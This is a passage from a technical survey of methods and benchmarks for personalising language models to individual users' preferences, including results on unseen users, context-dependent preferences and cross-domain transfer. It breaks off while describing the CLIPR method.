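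In one example, a question about a problem at work comes with the point "Communication with Supervisor". The right answer encourages the user to talk to their boss, and the wrong one discusses technical matters. Human raters, who were not the users, gave the right answers at least 4.8 out of 5 for covering the user's points and the wrong ones less than 1.5. They also rated the right answers 0.4 to 0.7 points higher for general helpfulness.

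No model in the main test passed 76% in any of the three subject areas:

| Model | Arts and entertainment | Lifestyle and personal development | Society and culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 65.45% | 70.88% | 66.76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.28% | 70.68% | 73.56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.36% | 75.94% | 75.51% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, given the user's points | 97.78% | 99.09% | 98.60% |

Nobody appears to have published scores for later models by December 2026. Ma and colleagues withheld the users' histories in the first three rows, so those rows show how often a good guess about what anyone would want matches what the particular user wanted. They don't measure how well a model infers preferences. Gemini 3 Flash may also have had an advantage from judging answers it had written.

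Ma and colleagues withheld the histories because adding them to the prompt made most reward models worse. Training a separate model to turn the history into a list of likely points made up for the loss and often led to a gain. For VPL with Llama 3.1 8B, including the history raised accuracy by 4.4 points on arts and 3.2 on lifestyle, and left it about the same on society.

Style may account for part of the scores. A simple classifier that saw only the frequencies of words such as "the" and "of" picked the right answer 61% to 65% of the time. Several of the reward models that Ma and colleagues tested scored in the same range, although they consider the classifier's accuracy low enough to rule out a shortcut. Paraphrasing all the answers barely changed the reward models' accuracy, which is better evidence that the models respond to content.

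They also argue that their benchmark is better than PersonalRewardBench at predicting which reward models will improve a system's answers. The evidence is thin. Across six reward models, the benchmark's rankings had rank correlations of 0.26 and 0.37 with the quality of the resulting answers, against 0.03 to 0.14 for the older benchmark. With six models, correlations of this size can easily arise by chance. An LLM judge also rated the answers by the same lists of points used to build the new benchmark, which favours it.

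The near-perfect scores in the last row show that the task is easy once the user's wishes are known. Real choices are messier, and other people's ratings are a poor substitute for them. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), trained annotators agreed only moderately about the quality of personalised answers. Reward models trained on such ratings had a correlation of about 0.3 with them, similar to that of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 used as judges. The paper recommends that users judge the answers written for them.

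### How predictable are people?

No model can predict people's choices perfectly, because people do not always repeat them. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, describe the room for personalisation as the gap between a pooled model's accuracy and the individual user's consistency. They assume, without measuring it, that human consistency is at most about 90%.

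A personal method can have little room to improve on a pooled model. Dong and colleagues studied five annotators who compared summaries of Reddit posts. At least one annotator disagreed with the others on 49% of the pairs, yet each sided with the majority 81% to 87% of the time. If the limit on accuracy is 90%, a pooled model that always predicted the majority's choice would leave a personal method only a few points to gain.

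Other measurements show how weakly people can hold such preferences. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between AI answers and then explain their choices. In 200 cases, the page secretly showed them the rejected answer as their choice, and they failed to notice 91% of the time. One participant, who had chosen an answer linking Lucifer to the planet Venus, praised the rejected answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, as specific and accurate. This is a reason to be careful with the explanations people give, though it does not mean that they would choose differently if asked again.

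Wu also tested a pooled reward model's tolerance for random error by reversing 10% of the training choices, which lowered its accuracy by only 0.9 points. This is another advantage of pooling, since errors largely cancel out over thousands of comparisons. With five or ten context examples, a single careless choice can change the inferred preferences.

Not all inconsistency is random, though. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) distinguish people who have no opinion and answer anyway from people whose preference depends on what they have in mind at the moment. A model can learn the weak preference of someone who picks the same answer in 75% of situations, but the choices of someone who has no view about two routine greetings are only noise. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful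 in 18.6% of cases, which would be surprising if their errors cancelled out.

A single rating is therefore a poor measurement. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), the average of about nine people's ratings of written answers had a reliability of 0.738 on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard formula gives a reliability of about 0.24 for one person's rating. This figure counts real differences in taste as error, so it understates how consistent each person is.

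Only a retest can measure how consistently people make the same choice. The small retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* implies a ceiling of roughly 80% on prediction accuracy. The same calculation gives about 71% for pairs where the first preference was only slight.

The ceiling on PersonalRewardBench may be closer to the lower figure, since pairs on which LLM judges disagree are often hard for people to choose between too. P-GenRM's 68% on PRISM would then be near the ceiling. If it is instead 80%, P-GenRM has closed less than a third of the gap between the pooled model and the ceiling. Both figures are uncertain because the lower one comes from 29 comparisons, and both count a participant who answered "about the same" the second time as inconsistent, which makes people look less predictable than they are.

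## Users who were absent from training

A deployed system mostly serves people whose data wasn't used to train it. The test users in PersonalRewardBench were also absent from training, and the pooled model predicted their choices better than VPL did. But a score for new users alone can't show whether a method performs worse on them than on training users or performs poorly on everyone.

### Four ways to misread a new user

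In the earlier two-type model, each user either "prefers short" or "prefers long" and makes their type's usual choice 80% of the time. Suppose a user of a third type picks the more plainly worded answer 90% of the time and doesn't care about length. If the short answers in the three context examples were also the plainer ones, this user probably picked all three. The model then assigns a probability of 98.5% to "prefers short" and 79% to the user choosing answer A, the short and obscure explanation of encryption, when this user would choose it 10% of the time.

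More examples don't solve the problem. Suppose length and plainness are unrelated in the later comparisons, so that this user picks the short answer half the time. The evidence for the two types rarely cancels out exactly. After 20 choices, the numbers of short and long choices differ by at least two in 82% of cases, and the model then assigns one type a probability of at least 94%. In half of all cases they differ by at least four, and the probability exceeds 99%. The model has matched the user to one of the types it knows, but its predictions are right only half the time. An encoder trained on two types can make the same mistake, because its training doesn't teach it to recognise a user who belongs to neither.

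A type of user can be missing because there were too few training users. If one person in 50 has a certain taste, a group of 20 training users has a 67% chance of including nobody with that taste. A group of 640 would include about 13 such people.

Users of a familiar type can also be misread if they supply too few context examples. In the two-type model, one comparison is enough to predict 68% of a user's later choices about length. Three comparisons raise this to 74%, and the model's limit is 80%.

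The fourth cause is that some context questions get the same answer from everyone, such as a choice between a correct answer and one with a factual mistake. If six of nine context examples are like this, only the other three help distinguish one user's preferences from another's. PReF addresses this by selecting questions on which users disagree.

### Seen and unseen users side by side

*One Adapts to Any* (January 2026) tested several methods on both groups. Besides the PRISM users, it included 40 people who had rated summaries of Reddit posts, also split equally into seen and unseen. Each seen Reddit rater supplied 100 comparisons for training, and each unseen one supplied 50 as context. Most of the methods used embeddings from the same reward model, which was based on Llama 3.1 8B and already trained on other preference data. The table gives average accuracy over 20 random splits. Meta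 Reward Modeling is the paper's own method.

| Method | PRISM: seen | PRISM: unseen | Reddit: seen | Reddit: unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 64.3% | 64.2% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| GPO | 64.2% | 64.2% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| VPL | 64.6% | 64.0% | 67.6% | 67.7% |
| PAL | 61.7% | 61.4% | 65.8% | 65.9% |
| LoRe | 63.0% | 63.1% | 68.1% | 68.6% |
| SynthesizeMe, prompted | 63.9% | 63.4% | 66.6% | 66.3% |
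| SynthesizeMe, fine-tuned | 64.3% | 64.5% | 68.2% | 68.0% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 64.8% | 64.9% | 68.7% | 69.0% |

The two groups never differ by more than 0.6 points, but a small gap doesn't necessarily mean that a method works well for new users. The pooled model has almost no gap because it treats everyone alike, and a personalized method that learns little about anyone won't have one either. None of the older methods clearly beat the pooled model on PRISM, so they had little advantage to lose with new users.

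Lee and colleagues (April 2026) did find one method with a large gap. They fine-tuned a much smaller language model, Qwen3-0.6B, and averaged their results over five runs. Besides Reddit and PRISM, they used PersonalLLM, a dataset with 1,000 seen and 1,000 unseen constructed users. In the version below, nearly every user follows one of ten existing reward models.

| Method | PersonalLLM: seen | PersonalLLM: unseen | Reddit: seen | Reddit: unseen | PRISM: seen | PRISM: unseen |
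|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 90.3% | 90.5% | 61.5% | 60.4% | 60.0% | 60.2% |
| VPL | 86.4% | 86.9% | 58.7% | 56.7% | 59.6% | 58.8% |
| PAL | 88.8% | 89.3% | 61.7% | 60.6% | 60.8% | 60.8% |
| LoRe | 89.4% | 88.6% | 62.3% | 61.0% | 60.4% | 59.7% |
| VRF | 95.6% | 95.1% | 63.3% | 62.4% | 62.1% | 61.6% |

PReF was the method that did worse on unseen users. On PersonalLLM, it scored 94.4% for seen users but only 81.1% for unseen ones, more than nine points below the pooled model. This is probably because seen users supplied 45 comparisons each and unseen users only nine. Most of these comparisons also revealed little about the user, since the pooled model could predict over 90% of choices without knowing who made them. On average, it would get fewer than one of an unseen user's nine choices wrong, compared with four or five of a seen user's 45. Missing user types can't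 explain the gap, because each of the ten types had about a hundred training users. When Lee and colleagues made the users more alike, the gap shrank to 3.9 points.

Among real users absent from training, VRF beat the pooled model by 2.0 points on Reddit and 1.4 on PRISM. VRF's 61.6% on PRISM is lower than the 64.2% that the pooled model reached in *One Adapts to Any*. The two studies constructed their PRISM pairs differently, but the contrast suggests that a reward model already trained on many strangers' preferences may help new users more than a better personalisation method.

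### The worst-served users

Average accuracy can hide poor results for some users. On PRISM, Meta Reward Modeling's accuracy was 53.2% for the worst-served half of unseen users, 43.9% for the worst fifth and 37.9% for the worst tenth. The older methods did worse on these groups.

Short tests can produce a score as low as 37.9% by luck, so it may not mean that the method gets some people's tastes backwards. Lee and colleagues had about nine test comparisons for each unseen PRISM user. If a method had a 65% chance of predicting each choice correctly for every user, the worst-scoring tenth of users would still average about 37% on nine comparisons. To find users whom the method really serves badly, researchers would have to identify them with one set of comparisons and measure the method's accuracy for them on another.

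### Making more of a few comparisons

Meta Reward Modeling mainly addresses the shortage of context examples. Like LoRe, it scores an answer with a weighted sum of shared reward functions, in this case just two. It also learns the weights from which every user starts:

1. For each training user, the method begins with the shared starting weights and takes one small step towards weights that fit 10% of the user's comparisons better.
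2. It uses the new weights to predict the other 90%.
3. It adjusts the shared functions and the starting weights to make these predictions more accurate, giving extra weight to users with large errors.

This method starts every new user with the same weights and adjusts them in one or a few steps. After a user has chosen three short responses, LoRe can put all the weight on brevity, whereas this method stays close to what suits people in general until it has more evidence. Fitting each user's weights separately instead lowered accuracy for unseen PRISM users from 64.9% to 63.1%, about the same as LoRe's. Accuracy for the worst-served tenth of users also fell by 1.8 points. Giving extra weight to users with large errors added only 0.4 points overall and 0.7 for the worst-served tenth, which is within the variation between splits.

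The method may adapt very little to each person. It uses the Adam optimiser, whose first step normally changes every weight by about the learning rate, which was 0.001 on PRISM. Unless the starting weights are themselves very small, a new user ends up with almost the same weights as everyone else. Much of the 0.7-point lead over the pooled model could then come from better shared functions. Testing the starting weights without any adaptation would show whether it does.

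All the methods tested became more accurate as unseen users supplied more comparisons. With few comparisons, VPL and GPO did better than LoRe, which improved noticeably only with more. Meta Reward Modeling led throughout, especially with very few comparisons.

The pattern was similar on PRISM, where VRF's lead over PAL was largest, at 1.9 points, when VRF had only one comparison from the user. One comparison gives little information about an individual, so this lead probably came more from what VRF had learned about people in general than from what it had learned about the user.

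VRF also represents its uncertainty about a user, which should help when the user is unfamiliar. On PRISM, its predicted probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by an average of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for the pooled model. But on Reddit with 150 comparisons per seen user, its average difference was slightly larger than the pooled model's, at 12.2 points compared with 11.6.

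VRF's weights depend only on the differences between a user's squared distances to the shared functions, so they don't show when a user is unlike every familiar type. With a scaling constant of 1, a user at squared distances of 0 and 1 from two functions gets weights of 73% and 27%. A user at squared distances of 9 and 10 gets the same weights, despite being far from both functions.

### Adding answers that nobody has judged

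*PerSPL* (October 2026) supplements a user's few comparisons with a large pool of single answers that have no user or preference labels. The method first trains a LoRe-style reward model on the comparisons, then uses the model's scores to guess which answers in the pool each user would like.

A single threshold on ordinary Bradley–Terry scores can't reliably separate liked answers from disliked ones. A model may score the preferred and rejected answers to one prompt at 101 and 100, and those to another at 1 and 0. It ranks both pairs correctly, but the rejected answer to the first prompt scores far higher than the preferred answer to the second. PerSPL therefore adds a penalty that pulls the average score of each pair towards zero. If the scores in both pairs became 0.5 and −0.5, a single threshold could separate them.

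For each user, the method then estimates how likely the user is to choose an answer with a given score. It labels the answers it can classify with high confidence, discards the rest, and retrains the model on both the comparisons and the new labels. For a new user, it fits the user's weights by the same process and keeps the shared functions fixed.

The next table gives accuracy for unseen users, with and without the extra answers and the penalty. The HelpSteer2 users are constructed to differ in how they weigh five human-rated qualities, and the two HelpSteer2 columns differ in how varied these users are.

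| Training data | HelpSteer2, less varied | HelpSteer2, more varied | Reddit, 100 comparisons | Reddit, 150 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 71.1% | 64.5% | 69.7% | 69.6% |
| Comparisons and unjudged answers, no penalty | 69.7% | 63.2% | 68.6% | 62.5% |
| Full method | 71.2% | 65.0% | 70.1% | 70.3% |

The full method gained 0.1 to 0.7 points for unseen users, compared with 0.6 to 1.9 for seen ones. A small gain makes sense, because the model labels the extra answers with its own guesses, which add no information about the user. If it mistakes a preference for plain wording for a preference for brevity, it will label short answers as liked and then train on that mistake. The extra answers may make learning from few comparisons more stable, but they can't teach the model about a type of user missing from its training data.

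On Chatbot Arena, PerSPL scored 81.0% for 19 unseen users who supplied 12 comparisons each. LoRe scored 78.4% and the pooled model 78.1%, and all three results varied by two to three points between runs. These scores are higher than on PersonalRewardBench partly because the data still included pairs on which LLM judges agree. VPL scored 61.9%, but it ran on GPT-2, while the leading methods used embeddings from an 8-billion-parameter reward model.

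### Preferences that no training user had

In the studies so far, unseen users came from the same population as the training users. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (October 2026) includes a harder test, in which the new user wants something no training user wanted. Its method, P3L, doesn't require data on who made which comparison.

P3L was designed for simulated control tasks, where each comparison is between two recordings of a machine's behaviour. It embeds each recording and subtracts the rejected recording's embedding from the preferred one's. It then uses principal component analysis to find the main directions in which these differences vary. P3L keeps each direction and its reverse, so if one stands for moving left, the other stands for moving right.

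A new user's comparisons determine the weight of each direction. If a direction gives each of the user's choices a probability of 80%, its reverse gives each 20%, and their weights are in the ratio four to one. The weights can therefore represent a user who wants the opposite of what every training user wanted. A direction can also represent a difference that no training user cared about, if the recordings vary enough in that respect.

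The researchers tested this in a driving simulation with three types of user, who value speed, driving in the right-hand lane or avoiding collisions, and with a robot arm that has four possible goals. They trained each method on all types but one, then gave it 30 comparisons from a user of the missing type. The table gives average accuracy over five runs.

| Type missing from training | VPL | P3L, anonymous data |
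|---|---|---|
| Driving: speed | 0.0% | 74.0% |
| Driving: right-hand lane | 68.0% | 90.0% |
| Driving: avoiding collisions | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| Robot arm: goal 1 | 36.0% | 100.0% |
| Robot arm: goal 2 | 33.3% | 100.0% |
| Robot arm: goal 3 | 0.0% | 77.3% |
| Robot arm: goal 4 | 100.0% | 100.0% |

VPL averaged about 42% on each task. Its scores of 0% can't be due to chance, since random guessing would get all 15 of the robot arm's test comparisons wrong only once in 32,768 tries. In those cases VPL must have consistently predicted the opposite of the user's preferences, as one would expect if it had matched the user to a type seen in training that had a conflicting goal.

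However, VPL also performed poorly when the training data included all the user types. It scored 66.7% on driving and 52.0% on the robot arm, slightly below a pooled model on both. Its predictions may simply have followed the majority of the training data regardless of the user, which would also produce scores of 0% and 100%. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that P3L can handle a missing type than that missing types cause VPL to fail.

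VPL also had practical problems. Unlike the text version, which has an attention layer, the version for control tasks accepts only a fixed number of comparisons, so the researchers had to train a new model for each number they tried. In two other simulations, a humanoid robot and a kitchen, larger context sets made the encoder return the invalid values mentioned earlier, so the researchers reduced the sets from 30 comparisons to 20 for the kitchen and to one for the humanoid, where P3L could use 250.

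Correct predictions did not always lead to better behaviour. For goal 3, VPL mispredicted every test comparison, yet a robot arm trained on its rewards earned 21.6 points by the user's true standard, not far below P3L's 24.6. For goal 4, where both methods predicted perfectly, VPL's arm did slightly better. P3L needed only two or three directions in these tests, but written answers can differ in many more ways, and the main directions may not capture rare preferences.

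### Artificial users in training, real people in the test

Another remedy for missing types is to train on many more kinds of user, because what a model learns from a limited group may not carry over to others. For example, PLUS's summaries did not help GPT-4.1 with PRISM participants who were absent from the summariser's training data.

Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026) generated over a million artificial comparisons for few-shot preference optimization (*FSPO*), a method first released in 2025, because real comparisons are expensive. In each training step, Llama 3.2 3B receives several of a user's comparisons and a new question. Training then raises the probability of the answer this user prefers relative to the one they reject. The model trains on one user after another so that it learns to adapt to the comparisons in its prompt. Optionally, the model writes a description of the user before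 it answers.

The largest dataset, Roleplay, has 1,500 personas that vary in age, gender and location. To make the data varied, Singh and colleagues had language models list different viewpoints on a question and write an answer from each. To make it consistent, they had a model check whether a persona's description was detailed enough to determine which of two answers the persona would choose. If it wasn't, the model picked an answer at random and added a matching detail to the description, such as a liking for hands-on experience. They also regenerated data where users disagreed too much, so that a model trained on the data could apply what it learned about one user to another.

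For personas and questions absent from training, GPT-4o read the persona and compared each method's answers with those of the original Llama model:

| Method | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|
| Prompting with the user's comparisons | 63.2% |
| VPL | 67.3% |
| Preference training, apparently without user information | 72.4% |
| FSPO | 82.6% |
| FSPO with a written description | 90.3% |
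| Original model given the true persona | 90.9% |

The third row suggests that much of the gain over the original model comes from preference training that would improve answers for anyone. FSPO's win rate was 65.7% with one comparison, 72.1% with four and 82.6% with eight, so it clearly beat training without user information only when it had eight comparisons.

Singh and colleagues then recruited 50 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person first judged some pairs of answers, which became FSPO's context, and then saw new questions, each with one answer from FSPO and one from a comparison model. The study used 11 questions. Participants preferred FSPO's answers to the original Llama model's 68.2% of the time, and to those of a model fine-tuned on the varied answers in the artificial data 72.3% of the time. The researchers summarise this as a 70% win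 rate, which is close to the 67% that PReF, also trained on artificial users, achieved with volunteers.

Training on artificial users can therefore prepare a model to write answers that real newcomers like. But neither comparison model had the same preference training without the user's choices, the version that reached 72.4% with artificial users. Participants may have preferred FSPO's answers partly because they were better for everyone. Giving FSPO another participant's comparisons would separate this general improvement from the effect of personalization.

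The study's conditions also favoured FSPO. Singh and colleagues balanced the participants by gender and continent, two of the traits they had used to build the personas. They also kept to harmless questions that call for a recommendation, such as which new hobby to take up. People's wishes on such questions differ in obvious ways, and a few choices can reveal a lot.

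## New subjects, tasks and kinds of preference

The user who chose three short technical answers now asks for a bedtime story and gets two versions, one of 150 words and one of 900. Both families of methods will probably predict the short one. An LLM judge's description of the user is "prefers short answers", and the earlier latent-variable model with two types of user gives the short story a probability of 79%.

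That probability assumes that a single preference covers every subject. Suppose instead that people have a separate preference about stories, which matches their preference about technical answers 60% of the time. The three choices then give the short story a probability of only 56%, and a thousand more technical comparisons would not change this. The model can learn how often the two preferences match only from training users who compared both kinds of text. A prompted language model has general expectations about stories, but a firm description of the user in the prompt may override them.

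### Context or misreading

If the user picks the long story, there are two likely explanations. The user may want short technical answers and long stories, so the description was right but the system applied it too widely. Or the user may have been choosing plain wording all along, so the system misread the technical choices.

The story alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. As long as the short technical answers are also the plain ones, "prefers short answers" will keep predicting well on technical questions, even if the user never cared about length. When it fails on stories, the user's taste will seem to depend on the subject. The encryption question is a better test because its short answer is the obscure one. If the user picks the longer padlock explanation, the system probably misread the earlier choices.

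*CUPID* (Kim, Lee et al., 2025) tested whether models can infer preferences that depend on context. In one example, a researcher wants to emphasise classical methods when writing with one colleague and computational methods when writing with another. Each of the 756 test cases contains eight earlier conversations with a simulated user, at least one of which shares the context of the new request. The best of ten models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, recovered 64.6% of what the user wanted in that context, and 49.1% of what it inferred was correct. When it saw only the relevant conversations, these figures rose to 84.5% and 69.6%.

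Using the wrong context therefore caused many of the errors, but some remained when every conversation was relevant. Kim and colleagues also examined 50 of DeepSeek-R1's worst responses and found that 86% relied on the wrong context. For Llama 3.1 405B, 40% relied on the wrong context and another 50% were guesses based on the request or common sense. Real conversations may be harder, because the simulated users always name the relevant person, place or activity in their requests.

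A model can also remember a preference correctly but apply it where it doesn't belong. In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) had ten models write formal messages, for example to a tax agent or a loan officer. Each model had a stored user profile with five preferences, such as a humorous tone or bold formatting. All ten models could recall every preference when asked. The table shows how often four of the models applied suitable and unsuitable preferences, with and without an instruction to use only suitable ones.

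| Model | Unsuitable, no instruction | Suitable, no instruction | Unsuitable, with instruction | Suitable, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.48% | 88.69% | 12.80% | 84.87% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.15% | 87.63% | 40.68% | 84.84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.99% | 87.93% | 14.04% | 84.75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40.95% | 87.33% | 21.52% | 86.55% |

The instruction helped a great deal, so the models could often recognize unsuitable preferences but did not act on this by default. Turning on extended reasoning made two other models apply more preferences, both suitable and unsuitable. Human annotators decided what was suitable, and Yoon and colleagues left out cases where people might disagree. The benchmark therefore measures knowledge of social norms, which can't be used to infer how long a particular user likes stories to be.

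For that, a system needs evidence about stories. *JARVIS-Bench* (2026), which uses records of real people's daily lives, gives some idea of how much evidence about the same subject helps. With a user's records from a single area of life, such as shopping or commuting, three sizes of GPT-5 answered roughly 37% to 50% of questions about that area correctly, compared with about 27% to 42% without any records. When the researchers removed one area's records, scores fell most on questions about leisure after they removed the leisure records.

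### AlignXplore+ on unfamiliar tests

In January 2026, Liu and colleagues tested AlignXplore+ on the three datasets used in its training and on six out-of-domain tests. They had made AlignXplore+ by training Qwen3-8B, and the table compares its descriptions with those of the original Qwen3-8B, which was prompted without this extra training and reasoned before writing. In both cases, Qwen3-8B then used the description to do the task, without extended reasoning. The figures are preference accuracy, except for HiCUPID, where an automatic evaluator scores written replies.

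| Test | Used in training | Prompted Qwen3-8B | AlignXplore+ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignX | Yes | 62.73 | 75.03 | +12.30 |
| MIND (news clicks) | Yes | 66.10 | 71.36 | +5.26 |
| Amazon (books) | Yes | 84.68 | 86.39 | +1.71 |
| MovieLens (films) | No | 75.13 | 75.80 | +0.67 |
| PersonaMem (replies in dialogues) | No | 54.36 | 58.08 | +3.72 |
| P-Soups: informativeness | No | 75.08 | 78.07 | +2.99 |
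| P-Soups: style | No | 87.50 | 86.33 | −1.17 |
| P-Soups: expertise | No | 83.50 | 82.50 | −1.00 |
| HiCUPID (written replies) | No | 60.05 | 62.42 | +2.37 |

Training added an average of 6.4 points on the familiar datasets and 1.3 on the others. It brought no gain on style and expertise. The prompted model led there by seven and six cases out of 600, so the two models are effectively tied on both.

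This may mean that much of what AlignXplore+ learned was specific to its training data. But style and expertise also left little room for improvement. All four context examples in a P-Soups case show the same preference, and the prompted model already scored over 80% on both. Training still helped on informativeness, where the prompted model scored lower.

For films, a description lost useful information. Qwen3-8B scored 88.57% on MovieLens when it read the user's raw history, almost 13 points more than with AlignXplore+'s description. On P-Soups style, it scored only 42.33% from the raw examples. A preference for a friendly style fits in a short description, but it's hard to fit in all the information about someone's taste that a list of films contains.

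Liu and colleagues' version of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on raw histories scored 97.90% on MovieLens, which was not in its training data either. It scored 70.16% on style and 60.16% on expertise, well above the original model reading raw examples but far below the models that used descriptions. So a model can apply what it learned in training to a new subject without writing a description, at least when the move is from books and news to films. The study did not test VPL or any other latent-variable method.

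*Learning to Adapt Cross-Domain Preferences via Meta-LoRA for LLM Personalization* (2026) reports a method that trains models specifically to adapt to new domains. On HiCUPID, the method reduced the loss in new domains by 47.9%, but its win rate was still 5.98 points lower there than in familiar domains.

### Predicting one person's clicks from another's choices

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a description based on one kind of choice could predict another. They used the forum replies in AlignX and the news clicks in MIND.

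| Test | Fine-tuned on raw histories | Prompted Qwen3-8B | AlignXplore+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| From AlignX choices to news clicks | 49.90% | 57.90% | 74.90% |
| From news clicks to AlignX choices | 49.80% | 50.40% | 51.10% |

AlignXplore+ predicted news clicks well from AlignX choices, but it did no better than guessing when predicting AlignX choices from news clicks. Each direction had 1,000 cases, so guessing would usually score between 47% and 53%.

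No user appears in both datasets, so the researchers matched different people. They turned each user's history into an embedding, compared every MIND user with every AlignX user, and kept the 1,000 most similar pairs. They then swapped the two users' choices within each pair, so a model had to read an AlignX user's history and predict what the matched MIND user clicked on, or the reverse.

The test therefore can't show that an individual's preferences carry over from one domain to another. Two histories probably match because they cover similar topics, so a description that mentions an interest in American politics could predict that the other person will click on political news. The description offers no obvious way to predict whether that person likes short articles or a friendly tone. The same user may also appear in several of the 1,000 pairs, which would make the results less certain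 than those from 1,000 independent pairs.

AlignXplore+ scored higher with the matched person's history (74.90%) than with MIND users' own histories in the main test (71.36%). This suggests that the matched cases were easier, or that the descriptions contained something that helps predict almost anyone's clicks. AlignXplore+ had trained on both datasets, so it could have learned what news readers tend to like. Because the cases differ, the result doesn't mean that a stranger's history is more useful. Testing the model with descriptions of randomly chosen AlignX users would show how much of the score depends on the match.

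Liu and colleagues attribute the poor result in the other direction to news clicks, which they consider too coarse to reveal the subtler preferences in AlignX. The way users were matched could also explain it. An AlignX user may prefer less agreeable replies, but there is no reason to expect a news reader with similar interests to share that preference, so even a perfect description of the news reader could fail to predict the AlignX user's choices. A proper test of transfer would need news clicks and AlignX choices from the same people.

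### Changes to the user's history

A real user's history may mix several interests. To imitate this, Liu and colleagues inserted a random MovieLens user's film choices into each AlignX user's history. In HiCUPID, they combined conversations about two topics. All the models they compared did worse as the added material increased, but AlignXplore+ remained the best.

In one mixed history, the prompted Qwen3-8B wrote that the user avoided animation and children's films, although the user had chosen *Home Alone* and *Who Framed Roger Rabbit?* AlignXplore+ described the film choices more accurately. However, the researchers combined interests that overlapped little and did not conflict, so this test does not cover conflicting preferences, such as wanting short technical answers but long stories.

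Many services record what people liked but not what they rejected. If the system sees only the three short technical answers, it can't tell that the user turned down longer ones. Liu and colleagues tested this by deleting the rejected items from every history:

| Test | Prompted Qwen3-8B: full history | Prompted Qwen3-8B: liked items only | AlignXplore+: full history | AlignXplore+: liked items only |
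|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignX | 62.73% | 58.40% | 75.03% | 63.76% |
| PersonaMem and P-Soups (average) | 75.11% | 64.92% | 76.25% | 65.30% |
| MovieLens | 75.13% | 80.66% | 75.80% | 83.60% |

Without the rejected items, AlignXplore+'s lead on AlignX shrank from 12.3 points to 5.4. Much of its advantage therefore depended on seeing both sides of a comparison. On the unfamiliar dialogue tests, the two models were about equal. Film predictions improved without the rejected items, perhaps because people often pass over films they would have enjoyed.

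AlignXplore's developers had earlier replaced the comparisons in AlignX with texts that each user had supposedly written. AlignXplore, trained only on comparisons, scored 65.33% with comparisons and 61.97% with these texts. Its lead over the same model before training fell from 7.7 points to 3.7. DeepSeek-R1 fell further, from 70.47% to 61.97%, matching AlignXplore.

The change of format may not explain all of these differences. The judge's accuracy when given the users' true preferences rose from 64.63% to 69.87% in the new test, so the new cases may have been easier. The result still shows that AlignXplore can use a kind of evidence it was not trained on, though with a smaller benefit.

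Chen and colleagues also compared the two formats by giving POPI the AlignX preference labels derived from each, without training the generator. Accuracy was 52.80% with labels from comparisons and 52.67% with labels from users' texts, so the original format made almost no difference once another model had extracted the preferences.

### Selecting reviews that sound like the user

A September 2026 comparison seems to contradict the poor results for VPL. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B write 64 explanations of why a product or place would suit a particular user. Each method picked one, and the researchers compared that choice with a review-style explanation by the user.

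They measured the overlap with ROUGE-L, which looks for the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps. If the sequence has L words and the texts have m and n words, the score is

ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n)

Suppose the user wrote "the quiet patio makes it great for lunch", and the model wrote "a great place for lunch on the quiet patio". The longest shared sequence has three words, either "the quiet patio" or "great for lunch". The score is 2 × 3 / (8 + 9) = 0.35, although the two sentences mean nearly the same thing.

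| Method | Amazon | Yelp | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPO | 0.2690 | 0.1957 | 0.1743 |
| VPL | 0.2628 | 0.1916 | 0.1697 |
| PAL | 0.2596 | 0.1902 | 0.1614 |
| PReF | 0.2598 | 0.1791 | 0.1526 |
| LoRe | 0.2503 | 0.1798 | 0.1544 |
| SynthesizeMe | 0.1962 | 0.1687 | 0.1381 |
| LLM judge without a persona | 0.2033 | 0.1677 | 0.1378 |

VPL came second among the existing personalised methods on all three datasets. SynthesizeMe achieved only 1% to 2% of the improvement that a perfect selector could have made over a random pick.

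VPL's score does not show that it learned anything about individual users. When Ma and colleagues gave each user another user's latent variable, fitted weights or context examples, the trained methods' scores changed by at most 0.0008, whereas VPL's lead over SynthesizeMe on Amazon was 0.0666. Qwen2.5-7B had already personalised the explanations using a summary of the user in its prompt, which may have left little individual taste for the selection step to match.

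The trained methods probably did well because they had learned which explanations tend to overlap with reviews. In each comparison, the researchers marked the explanation that overlapped more with the user's text as preferred, without having users choose. VPL's reward model was trained on such comparisons from many users. SynthesizeMe used some of each user's comparisons to write a persona, but its judge, Llama 3.1 8B, was not trained on the task.

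Overlap with someone's writing also doesn't measure what that person would choose to read. A user who writes hurried, repetitive reviews may prefer a clear explanation that shares few words with those reviews. Two measures of overlap, ROUGE-L and BLEU (which counts shared words and short phrases), picked the same best explanation in only 17% to 28% of cases on these datasets. VPL's result shows that it can learn a scoring task when it has suitable training data, but not that it can predict a person's choices on a new subject.

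### Asking the user

A system can also ask whether a preference applies to a new situation. Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, describe CLIPR, which learns rules in words through conversation:

1. A language model reads about ten sample requests with several possible actions for each, but without the user's choices. It looks for differences that might matter to the user, such as whether a drink is hot or cold.
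2. It asks the user about these differences and turns the conversation into numbered rules.
3. It uses the rules to choose actions for new requests, and the user accepts or corrects each choice.
4. If accuracy drops unusually far, the model can ask another question and propose new rules. CLIPR adopts them only if they do at least as well on the decisions made since the last change.

The researchers tested this on three sets of ambiguous household tasks. For each set, Claude Opus 4.6 simulated a user with fixed preferences. The scores are averages over four models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

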